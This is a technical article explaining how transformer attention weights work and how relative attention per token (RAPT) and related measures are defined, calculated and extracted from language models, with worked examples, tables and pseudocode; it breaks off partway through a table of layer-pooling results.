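# Relative attention per token: measuring how much a language model attends to a part of its input, and what the figure can explain

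## What attention weights are and why people read them

Relative attention per token measures how much a language model attends to one part of its input, such as a document a user has pasted in, compared with how much it would if it spread its attention evenly. Researchers calculate it from attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that the model produces whenever it processes text. Someone might cite a low figure to argue that a model barely used its instructions. Whether the figure supports that claim depends on what attention weights are and how the rest of the model uses them.

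### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The standard design is the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation.

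The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer). At this stage the vector holds general information about the token and its position, but nothing about its neighbours. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. According to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the small version of GPT-3 has 12 layers, the large one has 96, and more recent models have more. Every layer has an attention part, made up of several heads working in parallel, and a feedforward part, a small network that processes each position separately.

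Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at every position is a running total of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, then converts those scores into probabilities.

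Attention is worth studying because attention heads are the only components that bring in information from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. If the answer to a question is in a document 300 tokens back, some head has to carry it forward, possibly in several hops.

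The same design also makes attention weights harder to interpret, because the vector at a position soon picks up information about neighbouring tokens. In the top layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin, it usually represents the token that comes next. A head in layer 40 that attends to a word's position is therefore reading whatever the previous 39 layers have accumulated there, which may have little to do with that word.

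### One head over three tokens

At each position, a head multiplies the running vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the query as the kind of information the current position needs, the key as a label for what a position has to offer, and the value as the content the head passes along. These descriptions are metaphors for lists of numbers.

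Their example is the phrase "a scared, winged creature". One head might move information from the adjectives to the noun, which would help the model predict that the creature will "fly" or "shriek" rather than "debate". In a version shortened to three tokens, the head's query at "creature" might be (2, 0, 2, 0). The numbers here are invented, and real vectors are much longer.

| | scared | winged | creature |
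|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 2) |
| Query times key | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Score, after dividing by 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| e to the power of the score | 7.39 | 20.09 | 2.72 |
| **Attention weight** | **0.245** | **0.665** | **0.090** |
| Value | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Weight times value | (0.98, 0) | (0, 2.00) | (0.09, 0.09) |

To compare the query with a key, the head multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products (the dot product). For "winged" that is 2×2 + 0×0 + 2×1 + 0×1 = 6. The head then divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, here √4 = 2, to get the score. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, here 30.19. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the resulting vectors, which gives (1.07, 2.09).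 It then multiplies this sum by one more matrix to bring it to the full width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the stream at "creature".

The formula for attention has hardly changed since 2017. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) defines a head's contribution as softmax(q·k/√d) applied to the values and then multiplied by an output matrix, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors.

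An attention weight is the fraction of one head's attention that one position gives to one token. The position whose weights we read is called the query position, in this case "creature".

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −7, −6 and −8 would produce the same weights as 2, 3 and 1. The 0.665 on "winged" therefore shows that its key matched the query better than the other two keys did, but not whether the match was good. The weights must sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when every available token is a poor match.

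How concentrated the weights look also depends partly on engineering choices such as the division by √d. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it because dot products between long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push softmax into a range where training makes little progress. Without the division, the scores in the table would be 4, 6 and 2, and "winged" would receive 0.867 of the attention instead of 0.665.

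Computing the query and the key with separate matrices also lets a token such as "creature" attend mostly to other tokens. If a head compared the running vectors directly, Jurafsky and Martin note, a token would probably match itself best, since it is very similar to itself.

The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer. Each head has its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights, so another head in the same layer might put nearly all of its weight on "scared". Beckmann and Queloz add that a single head can perform several functions at once, so a label such as "the adjective head" is a simplification even when it fits the examples.

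### What a position can attend to

In the models discussed here, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The reason is training: a model that is learning to guess the next word would learn nothing if it could read that word. The causal mask enforces this. Before softmax, it sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of zero. For the three-token phrase, with an invented row for "winged", the full set of weights for one head looks like this:

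| Query position | scared | winged | creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| scared | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| winged | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0 |
| creature | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The first token's attention weight on itself is 1 in every head of every layer, whichever token it is, because it can't attend to any other token.

The mask limits what anyone can learn from the weights. Jurafsky and Martin discuss the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a version that ends in "too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A model that reads from left to right processes "it" before the ending, so its weights at that position cannot reflect which meaning is correct. In the schematic figure they reproduce, "it" attends strongly to both "chicken" and "road", which they call a sensible result.

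The same holds for a longer prompt, such as one with 200 tokens of system instructions (the developer's standing directions to the model), then a 700-token document, then a 100-token question. The last token of the question can attend to all 1,000 tokens, but the last token of the instructions can attend only to the 200 tokens of instructions. Because the document comes before the question, the weights at positions in the document are the same whatever the user asks. To see how the model divides its attention while answering, one has to read the weights from a position that can attend to the whole prompt.

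For a 1,000-token prompt, a model with 12 layers and 8 heads per layer, for example, produces 96 lists of 1,000 weights from the last position alone. Over all positions, it produces about 48 million weights that the mask has not set to zero. Nobody reads these one by one, so people want a summary figure for each part of the prompt.

### Why the weights invite interpretation

People read attention weights partly because they are convenient. Most of what a transformer computes is vectors whose individual entries have no obvious meaning to a person, but each attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens that a person can look up in the text. The model computes the weights in every run, so they need no extra experiment. Because they are never negative and sum to 1, it is natural to read them as shares of interest, and the word "attention" encourages this.

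Research papers also encouraged people to read attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a side benefit, "self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and reported that many of their heads showed behaviour related to the grammar and meaning of the sentences. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, go further and call each weight "a direct indication" of how important its vector is relative to the others. That is true almost by definition if it describes only the weighted average inside one head. They also say that the weights can give insight into relations between a model's inputs and its outputs, which is a much bigger claim because a good deal of computation lies between one head's average and the final answer.

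Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes how the habit spread through many papers that highlighted the tokens with the largest weights and presented the picture as the model's reasoning. In one of her examples, a question-answering model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and is asked "Where is Sandra?" The largest weight falls on the "garden" in Sandra's sentence, so the model seems to have found the right word and answered from it. Chaszczewicz calls this use of "importance" abstract and ill-defined, and I think the criticism is fair, because the word can mean at least three different things.

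### Attending, carrying and depending

Suppose the question in the 1,000-token prompt asks for the date of a meeting, which the document gives. Calling the document "important" to the answer could mean that the model attended to it, that information from it reached the output, or that the output depended on it.

Attention weights record where the model attends. The weights from the last token of the question give the fraction of each head's attention that falls on the document. They are enough to establish this fraction for that position and those heads.

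The information that reaches the output depends on more than the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues show that the choice of which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what it reads there and how it writes the result. Different matrices govern the two. In the creature example, if the value of "winged" changes from (0, 3) to (0, 0.1) and everything else stays the same, its weight is still 0.665, but it adds only (0, 0.07) to the result. "Scared", with a weight of 0.245, still adds (0.98, 0). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a known limitation of relying on the weights alone and describes measures that take the size of the value vectors into account.

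Information can also reach the last position indirectly, through another token. A head in an early layer may copy the date from the document into the residual stream at one of the question's tokens, and a head in a later layer may copy it from there to the last position. The last position then has a high attention weight on the question and a low one on the document, although the date came from the document.

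*What the output depends on* means the parts of the input or the model that would change the output if they were different. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part and measuring how the output changes. In the simplest form, described by Ferrando and colleagues, they delete a token and compare the probability of the answer before and after. The result can disagree with both of the other readings. For example, if the system instructions mention the same date as the document, the model may attend to the document, and information may flow from it to the output, yet deleting the document may not change the answer.

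A relative attention figure is calculated from attention weights, so it directly measures where the model attends. Using it as evidence about information flow or dependence requires additional support, and researchers have disputed since 2019 how much of that support exists.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of most of the vocabulary for that dispute. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

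The highlighted "garden" is plausible because a person who reads the two sentences would have picked the same word, so its plausibility is a fact about the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing for faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They say the claim that attention is inherently interpretable needs checking like any other. They also think no method will pass a strict test of "faithful" or "not faithful", because every explanation simplifies and will be wrong on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

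## Defining the measure and its arithmetic

Calculating relative attention per token (RAPT) starts with dividing the input into sections. A section is any named group of input tokens, such as the system instructions, a document or an image. Its attention share, A(S), is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens from one query position, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the section has |S| tokens and the query position can attend to n tokens in total, then

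**RAPT(S) = A(S) / (|S| / n)**

The bracketed term on the right is the section's share of the tokens. If attention were spread evenly, every token would have a weight of 1/n (the uniform baseline). The section's share of attention would then equal its share of the tokens, so its RAPT would be 1. A RAPT of 0.6 means that the section's tokens receive, on average, 60% of the baseline weight.

For the 1,000-token prompt, suppose that the weights from the last token of the question add up as follows. The attention shares are invented.

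| Section | Tokens | Token share | Attention share | RAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | 200 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Document | 700 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Question | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

The instructions get the largest share of the attention, but the question gets the most per token. The document has 70% of the tokens but gets only 20% of the attention, so its average token receives 29% of the baseline weight.

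*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) uses the same formula under the name "attention lift" and explains why it divides by length. When attention is close to uniform, a long section receives more of it simply because it has more tokens. The paper describes a value above 1 as more attention than "expected" from the section's length. That word is slightly misleading, because nobody expects a trained model to spread its attention evenly, even over text it doesn't use, so 1/n is only a fixed reference point.

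### Which average to divide by

The measure was in use before it had its current name. In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) wanted to find which sentences in the context, the passage supplied with a question, held the evidence for the answer. They averaged the attention weights over all the heads in a layer, then divided the mean weight per token in the evidence sentences by the mean weight per token in the context. A "relative attention" of 600% meant six times the context average.

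Later that year, a team with the same lead author studied vision-language models, which convert images into tokens and process them alongside text. Their paper, *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), introduced the name RAPT and divided by the average over the whole input instead. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adopted both the name and the new denominator, which it calls the global per-token average.

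The input average is always 1/n, whatever the model or text, because there are n weights and they sum to 1. Dividing by it is therefore the same as comparing with even attention. The context average is A(C)/|C|, where C is the passage, and it changes with how much attention the passage receives. It equals 1/n only if the passage as a whole has a RAPT of 1.

Suppose the sentence that gives the meeting date is 20 tokens long and has an attention share of 0.04, out of the document's 0.20. Its average weight per token is 0.04/20 = 0.002. The input average is 0.001, so the sentence scores 2. The document is 700 tokens long and its average is 0.20/700, or about 0.000286, so the sentence scores 7 against that baseline. Dividing the sentence's RAPT by the document's converts the first score to the second, since 2/0.286 = 7.

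If the document's share of attention fell from 0.20 to 0.02 and all the weights inside it shrank in proportion, the sentence would still score 7 against the document average, but its RAPT would be 0.2. The same evidence can therefore get seven times the average attention per token in the document and only a fifth of the average in the whole prompt, so anyone who reports "seven times the average attention" has to say which average they mean.

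The context average was a reasonable baseline for *SelfElicit*, which picks out sentences from a single passage. It didn't affect which sentences were selected, because the method highlights every sentence that scores at least half as high as the top one, and dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change that. When we compare text with images, or instructions with a document, neither section contains the other, so the whole input is the natural baseline. In the rest of this discussion, RAPT means the ratio to the input average.

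### What the formula implies

Multiplying a section's RAPT by its token share gives its attention share. Since the attention shares of all sections sum to 1, the mean RAPT, weighted by token share, is always 1. In the example, 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 0.286 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 1. The unweighted mean of the three figures, 1.93, has no particular meaning. If the token counts stay the same, one section's RAPT can rise only if another's falls.

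Zhang and colleagues trained a vision-language model by reinforcement learning on games and navigation tasks, and computed the RAPT of image and text tokens at 11 points during training. At the start, the image tokens scored 0.3397 and the text tokens 2.6979. If those two sections make up the whole input, about 72% of the tokens must be image tokens for the weighted mean to equal 1. By the end, the image figure rose to 0.3578 and the text figure fell to 2.6600.

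With only two sections, a rise in one figure requires a fall in the other, so the two curves amount to a single observation, although the paper treats their opposite movements as confirmation that training shifts attention from text to images. That observation is a rise in the image's share of attention from roughly 24.5% to 25.8%. With three or more sections, a rise in one section's figure does not show which of the others fell. In the example, a rise for the document could mean less attention to the instructions, the question or both.

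A section's RAPT also has a ceiling of n/|S|, because its attention share cannot exceed 1. In the example, the ceiling is 5 for the instructions, 10 for the question and 1.43 for the document. Even if the model gave the document all of its attention, the document would score lower than the instructions do now. Dividing a section's RAPT by its ceiling doesn't fix this, because the result is just the attention share.

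Since the ceiling depends on n, RAPT values from prompts of different lengths are hard to compare. Suppose a developer moves 200 tokens of instructions from a 1,000-token prompt to a 10,000-token prompt, and their attention share drops from 0.50 to 0.10. Their token share drops from 0.20 to 0.02, so their RAPT rises from 2.5 to 5 even though their share of the attention has fallen.

In a separate measurement on the puzzle game Sokoban, Zhang and colleagues report a starting RAPT of 1.417 for text and 0.411 for images. By the same arithmetic as before, about 41% of those tokens are image tokens, and the text receives about 83% of the attention. In the earlier measurement, the text received about 76% of the attention but had a RAPT of 2.70. Text has a much lower RAPT in Sokoban despite its larger share of attention, mainly because it makes up more of the input, which limits its RAPT to about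 1.7 instead of 3.6.

A section can also combine a low RAPT with a large share of the attention. *EWAM* (2026) describes a robot-control model that predicts future video frames along with the robot's actions, and reports both figures for each layer. At layer 13, the tokens for the planned action give 24.85% of their attention to the predicted frames and 13.37% to the current camera image. The predicted frames take up 240 tokens and the image 120, so the ratios to even attention are 0.59 and 0.63. The predicted frames receive nearly twice as much attention in total but slightly less per token.

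The predicted frames overtake the image at layer 13 when measured by total attention, but at layer 14 when measured by attention per token. Both results are correct because the measures describe different things. Total attention is the better guide to how much of a head's weighted average comes from a section, though value vectors also affect that contribution. Attention per token shows whether the section's tokens receive more attention on average than tokens in the rest of the input.

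A section's RAPT also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. When two sections merge, the RAPT of the result is the mean of their two values, weighted by token count. The document's 0.29 in the example combines the date sentence, which scores 2, with 680 other tokens that score about 0.24. A long section can therefore have a low RAPT even if the model attends strongly to a short passage inside it, and the only way to find out is to split the section.

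### Averaging over prompts and over an answer

Most published figures are averages. For one prompt and one query position, averaging RAPT across heads and layers gives the same result as computing RAPT from their mean attention weights, because n and |S| are the same for every head and layer. The two results can differ when the token counts vary.

Take the example prompt, where the instructions have a share of 0.50 and a RAPT of 2.5, and add a second invented prompt that has the same 200 tokens of instructions in a total of 4,000, with a share of 0.30. Their token share there is 0.05, so their RAPT is 6. There are at least three ways to put these together:

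| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two RAPTs | (2.5 + 6.0) / 2 | 4.25 |
| Mean attention share over mean token share | 0.40 / 0.125 | 3.2 |
| Mean attention share over mean section length divided by mean prompt length | 0.40 / (200 / 2,500) | 5.0 |

Averaging the RAPTs weights each prompt equally and compares each one with its own baseline. Readers will usually assume this method, and *EWAM* uses it. Its text instructions range from 59 to 85 tokens across 50 tasks, so the calculation uses each task's own token counts before averaging. The other two methods are defensible, but anyone who uses one should say so, because the highest result in this example is more than 50% above the lowest.

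Token counts also vary within a single answer, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) notes that the number of image tokens stays constant during generation while the number of text tokens grows. In *RAVE*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026) handle this by treating the answer so far as a separate section, alongside the system prompt, the image and the question, so that the four attention shares sum to 1 at every step.

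Their curves show the image's share shrinking as the answer gets longer. Attention spread evenly across tokens would also produce some shrinkage, since the image makes up less and less of the visible input, and a curve of raw shares does not separate this effect from a real loss of attention per token. In the example prompt, once the model has written 1,000 tokens, the next query position can attend to about 2,000 tokens. If the document's share has halved to 0.10 by then, its RAPT is 0.10/(700/2,000), which is still 0.29.

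In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead leave out the attention that goes to generated tokens and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This keeps n fixed at the length of the prompt, which makes different steps easier to compare. However, the figures then describe only how the model divides its attention within the prompt. If 90% of the attention has moved to the answer, the figures stay the same as long as the remaining 10% is divided in the same proportions.

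### The same ratio under other names

Several published measures are identical or closely related to RAPT, and most can be converted into one another. The "attention enrichment" in *EWAM* has the same formula as RAPT. So does the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) of Wu and colleagues, who study models that combine text with images, video, audio, time series or graphs. The AEI is the text's share of the attention divided by its share of the tokens, which is the text's RAPT.

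Wu and colleagues also define a Modality Dominance Index (MDI), the average attention per text token divided by the average attention per non-text token. The baseline 1/n cancels out, so the MDI is the RAPT of the text divided by the RAPT of everything else. The example prompt is all text, but the same arithmetic works if the instructions and question are treated as the text and the document as the non-text input. The instructions and question together have 300 tokens and receive 0.80 of the attention, so their RAPT is 2.67. The document's RAPT is 0.286, which gives an MDI of 2.67/0.286 = 9.3.

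The figures 2.67 and 9.3 differ only because the two measures use different scales. The AEI here can't exceed 3.33 because the section has 30% of the tokens, while the MDI grows without limit as the document's share of attention approaches zero. An MDI of 9 in one paper and an AEI of 3 in another may therefore describe the same division of attention.

In principle, the MDI can be calculated from the AEI and the token counts, but in practice the result depends on the order of averaging. For the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wu and colleagues report that in the last two layers the text gets 45.6% of the attention with an average of 118.6 tokens, and the image gets 54.4% with 3,584. These figures give the reported AEI of 14.24, but they give an MDI of about 25 rather than the reported 33.10.

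The difference arises because the AEI calculation uses average attention shares and average token counts, whereas the MDI calculation works out the attention per token for each sample and then averages. Samples with very little text have a lot of attention per text token, and they pull the second kind of average up. (The image, incidentally, has a RAPT of 0.56 here with more than half of the attention.)

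A measure's name does not reliably identify the quantity a paper reports. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses "attention ratio" for the raw attention share of image, prompt and generated tokens, averaged over all layers and heads. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* uses the same term for a figure calculated from the average attention per image token and per text token.

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) places ten random vectors between the prompt and the model's answer, and compares the attention per random vector with the attention per question token. It divides each group's share of attention by the number of tokens in the group, but leaves out the factor n that RAPT includes. This is fine for comparing two groups from the same query position, where n is the same for both. It is less useful across positions or prompts, because under even attention the figure would shrink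 as the input grew.

| Measure | Formula | In terms of RAPT | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share | A(S) | RAPT(S) × \|S\|/n | Document: 0.20 |
| Attention per token | A(S)/\|S\| | RAPT(S)/n | Document: 0.00029 |
| Attention lift, attention enrichment | A(S)/(\|S\|/n) | RAPT(S) | Document: 0.29 |
| Relative attention against the context | (A(S)/\|S\|)/(A(C)/\|C\|) | RAPT(S)/RAPT(C) | Date sentence: 7 |
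| Attention Efficiency Index | A(text)/(\|text\|/n) | RAPT(text) | Instructions and question: 2.67 |
| Modality Dominance Index | (A(text)/\|text\|)/(A(other)/\|other\|) | RAPT(text)/RAPT(other) | Instructions and question against document: 9.3 |

The constraint attention score resembles relative attention per token but can't be converted to it. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, use it to track how much a model attends to constraints in its instructions, such as a minimum number of sentences, while writing an answer. For each head and each generated token, they find the smallest set of tokens that together hold 50% of the attention. They then divide the fraction of that set that belongs to the constraints by the constraints' share of all the tokens in the context at that step.

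Once a token is in the set, this score ignores how much weight it has. Suppose that in one head the instructions' share of 0.50 consists of 0.45 on the first token and 0.05 spread over the other 199. A token that draws a lot of attention whatever its content is called an attention sink. Suppose also that the next five heaviest tokens are all in the question, with a weight of 0.01 each. The smallest set that reaches 50% then has six tokens, one of them in the instructions. Treating the instructions as the constraints, the score is (1/6)/0.20 = 0.83, which indicates that the model under-attends to them, even though their RAPT is 2.5, or two and a half times the even rate.

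The score equals what RAPT would be if every token in the set had the same weight and every other token had none. It therefore has the same ceiling of n/|S|, and its token-weighted mean over all sections is also 1. But the order of averaging matters even within a single prompt, because the size of the set differs from head to head. Qi and colleagues calculate the ratio for each head separately and then average over all the heads in the last four layers. Averaging the attention weights first would produce a different set of tokens and usually a different score, whereas for RAPT the two procedures give the same result.

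## Computing it from a model's attention vectors

Computing RAPT for a prompt requires a list of the tokens in each section and the attention weights from a chosen query position. The division takes a few lines of code, but it depends on several earlier choices, each of which can change the result by a factor of two or more.

### Marking the sections

Before a chat model receives its input, a chat template joins the instructions, the document and the question into one sequence. The template also adds tokens, such as markers that open and close each turn, the names of the roles and sometimes a default system message. Section boundaries have to be positions in this final sequence.

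The most reliable way to find where each section starts and ends is to tokenise the formatted text once and use the tokeniser's character offsets. Tokenising the sections separately and adding up their lengths can give the wrong positions, because the tokeniser may merge characters from both sides of a join into one token. Images need particular care because a single placeholder in the text can expand into thousands of tokens. Turning each section's first and last few tokens back into text and reading them catches most mistakes.

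The template's tokens can form their own section or be part of the section they enclose. Though few, they can receive a lot of the attention. Suppose the first instruction token, the attention sink that receives 0.45 of the instructions' 0.50, is a start marker from the template. Without it, the instructions' RAPT drops from 2.5 to 0.05/0.199, or 0.25. A separate section shows how much attention the template tokens receive, so it is usually the better choice.

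### Choosing the query position

With the chat template applied, the last token of the prompt is usually a marker that opens the model's turn, a few tokens after the last word of the question. The model uses the attention weights at this marker to predict the first token of its answer. It uses the weights at the first answer token to predict the second, so it is easy to be off by one.

| Query position | What the figure describes | Tokens in view, n |
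|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Attention as the answer begins | 1,000 |
| First answer token | Attention as the model predicts the second answer token | 1,001 |
| Mean over generated tokens | Attention over the whole answer | 1,000, then one more at each step |
| Mean over all prompt positions | Attention while the model processes the prompt | From 1 to 1,000 |

For their highlighting method, Liu and colleagues extract a vision-language model's attention from a single forward pass that produces one token. This takes little compute and suits questions whose answer is a word or a number. In a longer answer, the first token may be "The", and a head that retrieves a meeting date from the document may attend to it only when the date is about to appear. To study the date, one should read the weights from the position just before it in the answer.

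Averaging over the generated tokens gives a figure for the whole answer. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) do this in *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* for models that count objects in images. For each generated token, they average the attention weights over heads and then over layers, and sum them separately for the image, the prompt text and the answer so far. They then report the mean of each share over the answer. They find that more specific prompts shift attention towards the answer so far.

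However, their most specific prompts also ask for structured output, such as a list of coordinates, while the simplest ask for a single number, so the specific prompts presumably get longer answers. If the model attended evenly to every token after a 1,000-token prompt, the answer so far would get an average of 0.2% of the attention over a 5-token answer and 19% over a 500-token answer. Computing RAPT at every step with that step's own n, then averaging, removes this effect of answer length.

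The same problem arises when the query position stays the same but the text before it changes. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* trains a driving model to write its reasoning either before or after its decision. When the reasoning comes first, the decision tokens give 45.5% of their attention to generated text and 21.5% to the image. When the decision comes first, they give 23.7% and 29.1%. The paper describes this kind of difference as attention moving back to the image. But there is also much less generated text to attend to when the decision comes first, so without the token counts one can't tell whether the attention per image token has changed.

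Averaging over all prompt positions needs the most caution, because more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. If every position in the example prompt spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the instructions get an average share of 0.52 over the 1,000 positions, the document 0.47 and the question 0.005. Dividing these by the usual token shares gives 2.6, 0.68 and 0.05, even though each position's attention is spread evenly.

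To avoid this, one can compute RAPT separately at each position, counting only the tokens that position can attend to, and average over the positions that come after the section. Positions inside the instructions are uninformative because they can attend only to the instructions, so their RAPT is always 1.

### Extracting the weights

Most software for running language models does not keep the attention weights. It uses FlashAttention or a similar method, which works through the keys in blocks. For each query, the method keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores and a running sum of the value vectors, and discards the individual scores. The output is the same as with ordinary attention. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reports that this method is the default in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models.

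Hugging Face's Transformers library has a slower mode called "eager", which the company's *Attention Interface* describes as a simple matrix multiplication without optimisation. A user selects it with `attn_implementation="eager"` and then has the model return its attentions. *Attention backends*, also from Hugging Face, shows how to choose the mode separately for the image encoder and the language model, so only the part under study has to run slowly.

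Eager mode stores a weight for every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of the length. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and two bytes per weight, the sizes are:

| | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, one head | 2 MB | 20 GB |
| Full matrix, one layer | 64 MB | 640 GB |
| Full matrix, all layers | 2 GB | 20 TB |
| Last row only, all layers | 2 MB | 205 MB |

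Liu and colleagues reached this limit with models of only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Extracting the attention maps from two of their four model families required more memory than an 80 GB graphics card had, so they highlighted the images for those models using the attention of a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That was reasonable for highlighting, but it doesn't show where the original models attend.

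Reading from only one position avoids the problem, as the last row of the table shows. One can process all but the last token in the fast mode, keep the stored keys and values (the cache), then switch to eager mode and process the last token alone. The model then returns one row per head. Hugging Face's library allows the switch without reloading the model.

Another option is to save the query at the chosen position and the keys at all positions, then recompute the row from them. A few details are easy to get wrong. The queries and keys must already include the positional encoding, and the scale must be the model's own (usually 1/√d). Each query head must also be paired with the right keys, because in many models several query heads share one set. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, so four query heads share each set of keys.

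For longer texts, the fast kernel, the routine that computes attention on the graphics card, can add up the section's share as it runs. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) does this for the prompt's share of attention, and its derivation covers any fixed set of tokens. The kernel keeps a running total for all tokens and a second total for the tokens in the section, then divides the second by the first at the end. In the three-token example with "scared", "winged" and "creature", the second total for "scared" would be 7.39 and the full total 30.19, which gives the weight of 0.245 without storing any weights.

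Their kernels compute this share along with the statistics behind five published detectors of unsupported answers. Computing all of these adds 16% to the running time of Qwen3-8B at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. For one input of about 7,200 tokens with a 785-token answer, the standard method, which stores the attention weights, added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB of memory, while their kernels added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB.

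Computing the total attention that each token receives from all query positions takes more computation. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) also computes these totals in blocks, but it must finish the normalising total for every query before adding up the weights. Volodichev and colleagues need a second pass over all the scores for the same reason. RAPT avoids this because one can add up a section's share within each row, then average over the rows.

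Another method, FlashInspect from Blum and colleagues, exports only the weights above a threshold. It is suited to finding a few strongly attended tokens, but it can distort RAPT. In the example, a threshold of 0.001 might drop the weights for all of the document except the date sentence. The document's share would then fall from 0.20 to 0.04 and its RAPT from 0.29 to 0.06.

Companies that offer a model only through an API generally return text and sometimes token probabilities, but no attention weights, so nobody outside the company can compute RAPT for that model. Volodichev and colleagues have a smaller open model read the context and the closed model's answer, and take the attention statistics from the open model. They use these statistics to detect answers that the context does not support. A detector built on a model with 4 billion parameters beat the best of nine language-model judges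 on two of three benchmarks. However, the statistics describe how the open model reads the answer, and the closed model may have attended to something else when writing it.

### Averaging over heads and layers

The usual next step is to average the rows over heads, which leaves one vector of n weights per layer. The whole calculation for the last prompt token then looks like this:

```
# L layers, H heads, n tokens in the prompt
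# sections[S]: true or false for each token, shape (n,)
# visible[l]:  true or false for each token, shape (n,)

cache   = run(tokens[:n-1], attention="fast")
weights = run(tokens[n-1:], cache, attention="eager")  # L arrays, each (H, 1, n)

for l in layers:
    a     = mean(weights[l][:, 0, :], over heads)      # shape (n,)
    n_vis = count(visible[l])
    for S in sections:
        size = count(sections[S] and visible[l])
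        if size == 0:
            rapt[l, S] = undefined
        else:
            rapt[l, S] = sum(a[sections[S]]) / (size / n_vis)

# rapt has shape (L, number of sections)
```

Averaging over heads can hide a head that does something very specific. Suppose a layer has two heads, with these invented attention shares:

| | Instructions | Document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
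| Head 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| RAPT of the mean | 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.0 |

Head 1 attends only to the document, yet the document's RAPT is below 1, which suggests weak attention. With more heads, a single head like this changes the RAPT even less. The document's RAPT of 0.29 in the running example would result if one head out of 32 gave the document all of its attention and the other 31 gave it about 17% each.

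Taking the maximum over heads would reveal head 1, but the results would no longer be shares of a whole. In the table, they are 0.60, 1.00 and 0.40, which add up to 2. A model with hundreds of heads will also nearly always have one that scores high on a given section. Reporting the mean together with the spread over heads is safer, as is choosing the heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another. Some researchers instead learn a weight for each head, which requires labelled examples.

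One can also plot RAPT for each layer, as Liu and colleagues do, or average it over some of the layers to get a single number. The plot is better if there is room for it, because a section may have a high RAPT in some layers and a low one in others.

Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, offer one of the few comparisons of these choices. They train vision-language models by reinforcement learning, with the help of a signal based on how much attention each generated token gives to the image. By default they average the image's attention share over all heads in the middle third of the layers. In their view, the lowest layers mostly reflect position, and the highest ones depend so much on the next token that the figure becomes noisy. They varied the layers and the pooling one at a time and measured the trained model's accuracy on HallusionBench, a benchmark for hallucinations about images:

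| Layers averaged | Accuracy (%) | Pooling over heads | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle third | 66.6 | Mean | 66.6 |
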